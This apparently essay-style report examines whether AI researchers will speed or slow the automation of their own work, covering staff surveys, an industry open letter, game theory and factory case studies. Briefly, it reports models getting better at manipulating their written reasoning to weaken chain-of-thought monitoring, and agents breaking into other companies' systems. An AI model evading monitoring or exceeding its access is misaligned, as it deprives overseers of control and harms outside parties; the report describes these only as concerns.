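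Whether Amodei is right may not matter much to researchers' willingness to automate their work. An employee who came for the money and one who came for the mission both benefit if automation succeeds. Their interests would diverge only if the company considered stopping.

Researchers also care what other researchers think of them. Working fast made a man unpopular in the bank wiring room, but in AI research, a method that lets agents run experiments unaided counts as a research result, and whoever finds it can expect credit and promotion. Some of the best-known people in the field now work on such methods. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left it in July 2026. Two days later she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors (新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026)).

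In one experiment, researchers did the opposite of what the machinists did. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a test on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

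Anthropic's researchers published their result, whereas Roy's colleagues would have hidden one like it from the time-study man. The result didn't immediately threaten anyone's job, because people had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish, since it sells Claude. But staff who feared being replaced would have been unlikely to test the agents against themselves.

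A researcher who keeps a method secret can also lose that credit if a rival publishes the method first, and the secrecy will no longer protect them.

### Giving away the dull work

So far, people have often handed over work they were glad to lose. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff said that 44 percent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. One employee said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Others found that starting a conversation with Claude got them past their reluctance to begin a task.

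Many also liked what they could do with the time. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem, and said a very capable model was more like having "a million horses" than the faster car people imagine. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by now but felt excited, having realised that the pleasure came from what the code did and not from writing it.

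Automating the dull work can make a researcher more valuable. In the earlier example, eight weeks of a ten-week project went to coding. If agents do the coding in almost no time, a researcher who used to finish one project in ten weeks can direct five in the same time, which gives the company a strong reason to keep them. This holds as long as the other two weeks of work need a person.

The interesting part of the work, which researchers expect to keep, may be shrinking. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of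 the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. The comparison favors the models because it includes only moments when researchers had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when researchers had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers who hand over the dull work on the assumption that they will always keep the interesting part are relying on models continuing to do poorly in that second set of cases.

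### The job every company most wants to automate

AI researcher Daniel Paleka gives a reason to think that staff cannot be holding back very much. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Faster research helps with everything else, so until the gains from speeding it up start to shrink, companies have little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money.

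AI research is therefore under constant pressure to automate, and Paleka concludes that delays in automating it are "real", meaning that they probably reflect the difficulty of the work. A teacher's work, by contrast, might resist automation only because nobody has tried very hard yet. Paleka therefore expects automation to advance fairly steadily in AI research and to come later and more suddenly for teachers and novelists.

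*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some recent support for the premise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sums up the core business plan in Anthropic's pre-listing filing as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

If the pressure is that strong, Paleka thinks it would be odd for a big reserve of hidden capacity to remain unused, since using it would be an easy gain. Companies also need less cooperation from researchers than a factory owner needed from workers. Much of a researcher's work is typing, so the company can record it and train models to imitate it. Even if an engineer never writes down how to rescue a failing training run, each rescue leaves a record of every command they typed.

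But employers who want to find hidden capacity may still miss it. Mathewson's executives also had strong reasons to stamp out restriction, and most of them believed they had. A recording of a researcher's work leaves out the experiments they chose not to give to an agent and their reasons for dropping an idea before typing anything. Researchers' judgement, which is the easiest thing for them to withhold, is also the hardest to copy. Paleka points out that good ideas are hard to train for, because the evidence for them is sparse and arrives long after someone has the idea.

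The argument is also about what companies want, and an employer that badly wants automation would push reluctant staff as hard as willing ones. The argument makes large-scale hiding less likely, but it doesn't show that any researchers are enthusiastic.

### How staff feel about it

The best evidence on researchers' willingness comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's employees, and it is mixed. Some employees said they missed coding. One missed the flow of rewriting code but was now so much more productive that they would "gladly give that up". Another said that a day of prompting Claude was "not very fun or fulfilling". Several had mixed feelings, including one who was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually "make me and many others irrelevant".

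Some employees also missed talking to their colleagues. One employee asked Claude 80 to 90 percent of their questions, which colleagues would once have answered. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but admitted that they now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed.

*When AI builds itself*, published about nine months later, includes some gloomier remarks. One employee wrote that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running, and that each favour created a small debt and made people more aware of one another. Claude is faster and creates no debt, they wrote, but every request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", because everything was automated and better than they would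 ever be. On bad days everything broke, and they realised they had "no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third, who had not written any code for about five months, called the experience a "crazy adventure".

None of these people said they had slowed down as a result. They seem to regret what automation is doing to their work and to carry on with it anyway, which fits this view better than the first one. It also suggests that researchers may automate their work willingly without being happy about it.

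Such remarks may not be fully candid. The 2025 survey was not anonymous, and the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name. Of the 132 people who answered, 68 responded to posts on internal channels and 64 to direct messages sent to 207 people. The company interviewed the first 53 to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part, and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Staff would also be unlikely to tell their employer, on a form with their name on it, that they were hiding what Claude could do. The regrets are more believable than the enthusiasm, since people had less to gain by expressing them.

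The 2026 remarks come from internal discussions, and Anthropic used them with permission. Anthropic chose which ones to print, so they cannot show how common each feeling is. It included unhappy ones, which counts in its favour, though an employee's complaint that Claude has made them feel useless also promotes Claude by making it look capable.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had asked engineers and others at an AI company what they would do once they succeeded and no longer had jobs. Some expected to be "clicking 'accept suggestion' all day", and others said, "I'll be taking a much-needed vacation" (openparliament.ca). Duvenaud said the conversations had radicalised him, because "No one has really thought this through."

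This is one person's recollection, and some of the answers were probably jokes, but people trying to protect their jobs would not answer this way. Anyone with $44 million in shares can afford the vacation. The others sound like the warehouse workers who worked fast because they had not noticed that it would hurt them later. That willingness could disappear once the harm became obvious.

### How long the willingness might last

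Almost all of this evidence comes from a period when agents still needed researchers. In August 2025, more than half of Anthropic's respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. People who happily hand over eight weeks of coding may be less willing to hand over the two weeks of judgement, which they enjoy and which are the reason the company still employs them. The employee whose good days felt pointless may be an early example, because those were the days when the automation worked. Reluctance once only judgement is left to automate would also delay projects the most.

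The financial incentive may also lose its effect once employees sell stock. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after Anthropic announced its results for 2026. If the specialist with $44 million in stock sold the full 45 percent, $24.2 million would be left. A demonstration that raised the company's value by 2 percent would then add $484,000 to the value of those shares. With the bonus, the specialist would gain $984,000, less than the later losses of $1.35 million, so under the model the specialist would again do better to hold back.

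Someone with $20 million in the bank may not bother to protect a salary. They could leave, a possibility Palazzolo raised in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing. Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission (Fortune, 2026), but the money also makes it easier for committed people to stay and refuse work they think dangerous.

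Later recruits have less to gain from shares. Anthropic's employees hold options to buy stock at an average of $2.91 a share, about one twenty-eighth of its value when the price was $83. The company would have to be worth more than $40 trillion for shares received at the listing price to grow as much. Later recruits may also have more of their careers ahead of them, and so more to lose if the job disappears. They should therefore be the least willing to automate their work if willingness depends mainly on shares, but as willing as anyone if it depends on belief in the work or the respect of other researchers.

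## The case that researchers will slow automation for the sake of safety

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies.

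An early version of the letter listed 1,171 names. The count reached 1,224 within a day or so and had passed 1,300 by September. Many signers run the research that worries them, including Pachocki at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao at Meta. Amodei and other managers signed the same document as their staff, whereas workers in Mathewson's factories hid from their managers what they could do.

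The signers want the option of slowing down later, with support from some outside body. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately or alone. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

### The prisoner's dilemma

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Without it, a worried researcher at Meta might assume that researchers at OpenAI are content, and see no point in proposing a joint slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

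Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual name for this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by looking after itself, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, they split it equally. If only one races, it takes 90. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe that makes the market worthless is 10 percent if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs:

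| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| A races | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B slows down, A gets 72 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 8 by slowing down. So A races either way, and so does B. They get 35 each, but would have gotten 45 each if both had slowed down.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much danger a company might accept if it cared only about its own share. If B went slowly, A would rather race unless doing so brought more than a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

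The signers' "tools" would have to make slowing down the better choice for each company. In this example, racing always earns a company 27 more than slowing down, so a penalty of more than 27 for racing would be enough, whatever the other company did. To enforce that penalty, an agreement would need a reliable way to check who is racing. The companies may also need the government's permission. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk breaking antitrust law.

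By contrast, an employee of A who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe should want A to slow down even while B races, because slowing down alone lowers the risk from 30 percent to 20. But if A is the more careful company, and letting B take the lead would raise the risk to 35 percent, the same employee should want A to keep racing.

Whether a safety-minded researcher should slow their own company down depends heavily on how dangerous it would be for a rival to take the lead. Many researchers seem to think their rivals would be worse. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has observed that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, claims that can't all be true.

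Researchers might be able to slow automation without stopping work. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose identifying the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computing power towards applying AI in other fields, or towards research that makes further automation safer. A researcher who had been using agents to design better training methods might spend a year using them to find security flaws instead. This would slow automation without threatening anyone's salary, though it might still delay new cures and other benefits.

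### How many researchers are worried

The letter's signers are a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a count by Andrew Trask from the evening the letter came out:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

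These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the LinkedIn totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and other staff. Mowshowitz also notes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed. Some people who agreed with the letter may not have heard about it in time or may not sign open letters.

But the signers do not all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that its phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from hacking to the end of humanity.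 Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, since it let people with different beliefs sign. But it also means that not all of the 1,300 signers have promised to slow down.

Interviews can show what people mean, and Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, almost a year before the letter. Twenty of them ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, which may partly reflect how they were recruited. Seven were found through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI alignment. People who have written about an intelligence explosion, or who know people in AI safety, are more likely than most researchers to worry about such an explosion.

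In the interviews, researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company said colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

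Company researchers may take the idea more seriously because they have seen earlier doubts proved wrong. But interviewees also suggested that "deep believers" are more likely to leave universities for these companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Whatever the explanation, the split helps the case for a safety slowdown, because only people inside the companies can slow the work directly, and they find the danger most plausible.

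Yet a researcher can think automation is one of the greatest dangers in AI and still oppose most ways of delaying it. The researchers were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if AI crossed them. One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following such rules. Another worried that a fixed limit would ban useful progress and later look "pretty silly". Almost all favoured more transparency, which would help outsiders watch automation but need not slow it down.

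### Leading the research while warning about it

Pachocki signed the letter and leads the research that OpenAI is trying to automate. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that he was worried because the company can rely on this check less and less. Newer models, he wrote, are better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He expected general AI progress to depend increasingly on whether people could be confident in their monitoring.

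He called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared the same safety standards. He wanted companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandated and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. The company had already paused some training that summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

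But in the same essay Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he did not think researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly, especially in the short term. This matches company A in the table, which would prefer that both companies slow down but races because it expects the other to race.

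Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems and other infrastructure from dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument would make sense if somebody else were certain to build the dangerous systems anyway. But it would be much weaker if the leading companies could all agree to wait, because there would be less to defend against.

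As chief scientist, Pachocki can do far more to slow automation than most of the other signers. He could insist on stronger evidence of safety before each large training run, and the staff would have to produce it. The best evidence for a safety slowdown would therefore be senior people using their ordinary authority in this way. This would look like management rather than resistance, and outsiders might never hear about it.

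### Leaving the company

Researchers with less authority can refuse to take part by resigning. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the statement in which he accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Coxon was hopeful about pacing agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

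Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported much of what the departing researcher said, but stayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people with the most power to slow the work are also the most concerned about it, and so far most of them have chosen to continue it.

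David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour that nuclear plants need. In his view, OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

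Robinson's departure probably did little to slow automation directly, since his job was to report on safety. It might even speed up launches if his successor asks fewer awkward questions. This is a general weakness of resigning over safety, because the people most worried about AI often work on making it safer, and their departures make a company less cautious before they slow it down. OpenAI had already lost several safety staff in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)). Coxon's case is different because he worked on making models more capable.

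Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, thinks safety-minded staff should leave anyway. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) conceded there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model out. He has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, but this also means he could offer people who left somewhere to do safety work.

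The usual reply is that somebody less careful will replace any researcher who stops. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, described former colleagues who felt trapped by this thought because they also believed they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

Suppose a researcher resigns, the post stays empty for four months, and the replacement then gets 90 percent as much done. Over two years, the company loses about six months of work: four while the post is empty, and a tenth of the remaining twenty. That is a quarter of one person's work, or half a percent of the work of a team of 50. If the researcher could have stayed and insisted on checks that slowed the whole team by 1 percent, staying would have delayed automation about twice as much as resigning did.

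The loss would be larger if the person were a specialist who was hard to replace, or if so many people left that good successors became scarce. But an AI company, unlike other employers, can give some of the work to agents. A researcher who resigned to slow automation might therefore cause the company to automate their job sooner.

The calculation also leaves out what people do after they leave. Benton was about to join METR, where he hoped to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Coxon's resignation led Hubinger and Marks to speak publicly about the danger, and Benton said it made him want to explain his own departure in more detail. None of this depends on how quickly Anthropic filled the vacancies. A resignation can therefore matter more as a warning than as a loss of labour, although later warnings may attract less attention than the first.

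The claim that someone else will do the work is also a weak argument, because people could use it to excuse almost any harmful job. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon said that colleagues were close to resigned to the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought there was "a decent chance" of it all spiralling out of control. If thousands of researchers each stay because the others are staying, their fatalism helps keep the race going.

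### Staying and doing the job badly

In 2026, an engineer angry about OpenAI's agreement to work with the US military argued on an internet forum that the company's employees should stay but stop doing good work, rather than resign. The engineer suggested that they overlook bugs, skip reviews of AI-written code, and spend their time on meetings and office politics, and said they would easily find other jobs if OpenAI eventually fired them. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but someone who feared automated research could use the same methods.

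Most of those who replied objected that this was dishonest. They argued that people who take a job let their colleagues believe they are all on the same side. Someone who secretly works against the company breaks that trust every day, even though they could honourably resign. One critic added that the damage would spread, because anyone who knew about it would wonder whether they might be next. The same critic thought that joining a company with the intention of doing a poor job would still be doubtful, but less bad than turning against colleagues after earning their trust.

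Others defended all or part of the proposal. They said an employment contract is a promise to do certain work for pay, not to pursue whatever the chief executive wants. The engineer also argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed employees' trust first, because people had joined what they thought was a charitable project for the benefit of humanity. Some took a middle position. They thought it was acceptable to do only what the job requires at a company that does serious harm, but not to lie or plant faults.

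The honesty objection is strongest when slowing the work depends on deceiving people. A researcher who tells a manager "I won't work on this" isn't deceiving anyone, nor is a group that refuses openly, as the DeepMind staff in London have considered doing. Pretending to review code is a lie whatever the motive. Leaders who broke their promises may have lost the right to loyalty, but the lie also deceives colleagues who broke no promises and rely on the review.

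Bad work is also a poor way to make AI safer. If nobody properly checks the code that agents write, the company may go just as fast and understand less about what it is building. Secret slowness cannot help solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a rival has no reason to slow down in response to something it cannot see. If managers found out, they might stop trusting anyone who had raised safety concerns and keep those people away from the decisions where caution matters most. Researchers who want to slow automation for safety therefore have practical as well as moral reasons to do it openly.

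### Whether the worry changes what people do

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, rejects any slowdown. "We can't pause," he said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with China as company B. It is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one to the letter, whose signers asked for an international effort to avoid that. But a rival government is likely to be much harder to check than a company in San Francisco.

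Nobody knows how hard China would race if the United States slowed down. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that AI companies in China were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money. That is one person's impression from 2025, and Chinese models have been catching up since. Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage the risks. But the country could extend its lead by automating AI research, which is what they want the option to slow down.

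Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that the companies mean what they say. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki's essay, published the same week, called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors could enforce.

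His criticism also affects how much we can infer from the employees' signatures. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, at little or no risk to their careers. The companies' support probably attracted more signatures, but it makes each one weaker evidence that the signer would defy their company.

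Work at OpenAI did not noticeably slow after the letter. By mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began keeping count in January 2025 (Kahn). On 28 August, a month after the letter came out, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. But only about 3 percent of its employees had signed by the end of the first day, so even if all of them had slowed their work, the change might not have been visible in the company's totals.

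A fair test would compare how signers and similar colleagues who did not sign changed their use of agents and their choice of projects after July. No such comparison has appeared. Even if it found no difference, that would not prove the signers insincere, because they said they wanted everyone to slow down together, and nobody has yet given them the means to do that. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder to find, though someone who feels that way may still look for them at work.

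Signers' daily work would reveal less than their response when their own company opposes a rule that would also bind its rivals, because the excuse that a competitor would race ahead is then much weaker. OpenAI's roughly 350 early signers faced this situation when the company lobbied against audits, and they could object without slowing any experiments.

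## Does employee resistance delay new technology?

People often complain about a new tool and then use it anyway. If researchers are reluctant to automate their work, whether for their own sake or for everyone's safety, this slows AI research only if it actually delays their employer. Delays caused by reluctance are hard to identify, because a company may also adopt a tool slowly when the tool isn't worth having. One group of economists avoided this problem by inventing a useful tool and giving it away.

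### A new way to cut footballs

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues offered some of these factories a cheaper way to cut the panels (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Cutting hexagons wastes only about 8 percent of the sheet because they fit together without gaps, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutting them wasted 20 to 24 percent. The economists paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he failed. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, happened to watch a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that arranged its pentagons differently. He and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die to copy the pattern, and learned only later that mathematicians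 already knew it as the densest known packing of regular pentagons.

The new die produced about 272 pentagons from a sheet that used to yield 250. This lowered the total cost of a ball by about 1 percent, a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8 percent. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the owner paid for all the extra time, a typical firm would have recovered its costs in 43 days.

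In May 2012, the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed each one how to use it. They expected these firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made at least 1,000 balls with it. Ten of the 18 firms that told the economists why they weren't using the die said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

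The cutters had a good reason to resist the new die. More than 90 percent of firms paid them by the piece, so they gained nothing from saving leather, and the die slowed them down. In later tests, they took about 27 percent longer to cut each sheet with it. Pentagons account for roughly a third of cutting time, so a cutter on an unchanged piece rate would have earned about 8 percent less per hour, a loss of around $12 a month. The typical firm stood to save $413 a month, so its owner could easily have made up the difference. One owner said he paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees (about $1) for the day, which he called "not a big deal".

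One of the largest firms in Sialkot bought 32 of the dies over the same period, although it had not received a free one. Unlike most firms there, it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so they lost much less pay if they worked more slowly.

### Why the owners believed their cutters

At least one cutter also misled his firm's owner about the new die. The owner had told the research team that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet and was not worth adopting. When the team timed the cutter without the owner present, the cutter said he could get ten to twelve extra. The owner then came in and asked how many extra he could get, and the cutter answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot. He got 275 pentagons, about 25 more than usual, and the firm later adopted the die.

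It may seem odd that an owner would take advice from someone with a reason to mislead him. Atkin and colleagues explain it with a model in which a new tool can be one of three kinds:

- It is slower and saves nothing. The owner and the cutter both want to reject it.
- It is faster and costs the same to run. Both want to adopt it.
- It is slower but saves material. The owner wants it and the cutter, on a fixed piece rate, does not.

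The cutter knows which of the three kinds of technology a new one is, but the owner doesn't. The cutter's advice is right for two of the kinds and wrong for the third. If the owner expects the third kind to be rare, it makes sense for him to follow the advice, even though he knows it will sometimes mislead him. The new football die was an example of the third kind.

Firms' experience with an earlier invention supports this explanation. In 1994, firms in Sialkot began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which made cutters faster. All 14 owners who remembered how long adoption took said it was less than six months, and 23 of 24 said their cutters had not resisted. The owners were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, but their answers suggest that the cutters were not opposed to new technology in general.

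AI researchers could mislead managers in the same way. They have good professional reasons to reject an agent that makes careless mistakes, and they usually welcome one that saves them time. A manager who has found their advice reliable on both kinds of agent has little reason to doubt them when they say an agent isn't ready to choose experiments.

### What a bonus changed

The economists then tested their explanation. In late 2013, they randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. They gave both groups a reminder and offered another demonstration. In one group, which had 15 firms, they also told each owner about the conflict of interest and offered one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120) about a month's pay if they showed the owner that they could use the die well. The offer included printers because the new pattern slightly changed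 their work too.

Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the firms offered the bonus had adopted the die, compared with none of those that got only the reminder. Atkin and colleagues estimated that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points, though with so few firms, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 to 56 points. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because they checked all of the nearly 26 million ways the random draw could have divided the firms and none would have given a larger estimate. About a year after the bonuses, the estimate had fallen to 27 points and the evidence was weaker, partly because one firm in the reminder group had also adopted the die.

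The bonus probably didn't work just by paying part of the cost of changing over, because it was small compared with what the firms were already giving up by not adopting. In simulations, a subsidy of that size raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought the die had only about a 1 percent chance of working. The bonus may have convinced some owners that the economists really believed in their invention, and that explanation is harder to rule out.

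The five firms that adopted after the offer had already owned the die for well over a year. If the bonus worked by getting cutters to tell the truth, resistance had delayed those firms by at least that long. But eight other firms in the same group did not adopt it. Five of them had refused to take part, including one where the cutter said the money was not worth "all the tensions in future". The other three took part and carried on as before. So resistance seems to have delayed some firms for a long time, but it was probably not the only reason adoption was slow across the city.

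### When workers help to plan the change

A bonus is one way to overcome resistance. A famous experiment at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, seemed to show that letting workers help plan the change was enough. Lester Coch, the factory's personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, reported it in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948). The factory often changed its workers' jobs, and output tended to fall afterwards.

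Coch and French compared four groups of workers whose jobs and piece rates were about to change. Managers announced the change to 18 pressers and answered questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new job and set the new rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven folders, everyone took part.

The factory's standard was 60 units an hour. The pressers' output fell to around 50 and stayed there, and 17 percent of them quit within 40 days. The folders who had representatives were back up to 61 units an hour within about two weeks. The groups in which everyone took part recovered even faster and ended up about 15 percent above their old level. When Coch and French later brought the 13 remaining pressers together for another change and let them all take part, the pressers also quickly reached the expected output.

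A fall from 60 units to 50 turns ten weeks of work into twelve, but the comparison was not fair, so this delay may be harder to prevent than it looks. Desmond and Wilson (2018) point out in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that the pressers were already known for limiting their output to 50 units and for picking on a colleague who produced more. After managers broke up that earlier group, she reached 92. The pressers' flat output may therefore reflect an old quota as much as anger about how managers announced the change.

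The folders may also have agreed because they were poorly informed. To persuade them that costs had to fall, managers showed them two garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of the other in 1947. Yet American consumer prices had risen by 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947. The workers had recently joined a union to negotiate their piece rates, and a union official with industry figures could have questioned the managers' claim. William Gomberg, an engineer at the union, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment, which the factory's owner, Alfred Marrow, thought improbable. Gomberg also linked a walkout in the same period to the experiments, while Marrow blamed it on a quarrel inside the union.

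Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017), in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organisational Action Research*, add that the workers could influence how they reached management's goals but not the goals themselves. They also doubt that fewer complaints and resignations meant workers were happier. Workers may have kept quiet because they thought the researchers would report them, or stayed because there were few other jobs nearby. Later experiments at other Harwood factories and in Norway, where the unions knew about the experiments, did less to confirm the original result.

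The Harwood study is therefore decent evidence that a group can hold its output down for weeks after an unwelcome change, and weaker evidence that consultation will prevent this. AI researchers already have more say than the folders did, since they design much of the automation themselves. But if they worry that they will eventually have no job, having a say in how their work is automated does not resolve that worry.

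### Unions and new technology

If resistance usually caused long delays, the delays should be easiest to find where workers can resist together, as in unionised companies, but the evidence is mixed. *Unions and Innovation* (2003), by Naercio Menezes-Filho and John Van Reenen, reviews the research. North American studies consistently found that unionised companies spent less on research and development, but European studies, most of them British, generally did not. Even the North American studies reached no consensus on whether unions affected how quickly companies took up new technology.

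Even if no employee obstructs a new machine, a company may spend less on research because it expects the union to demand a share of the returns once the money is spent. This also delays technology, but the delay comes from the employer's caution about future pay negotiations. Frontier AI companies are racing one another and have so far shown no such caution.

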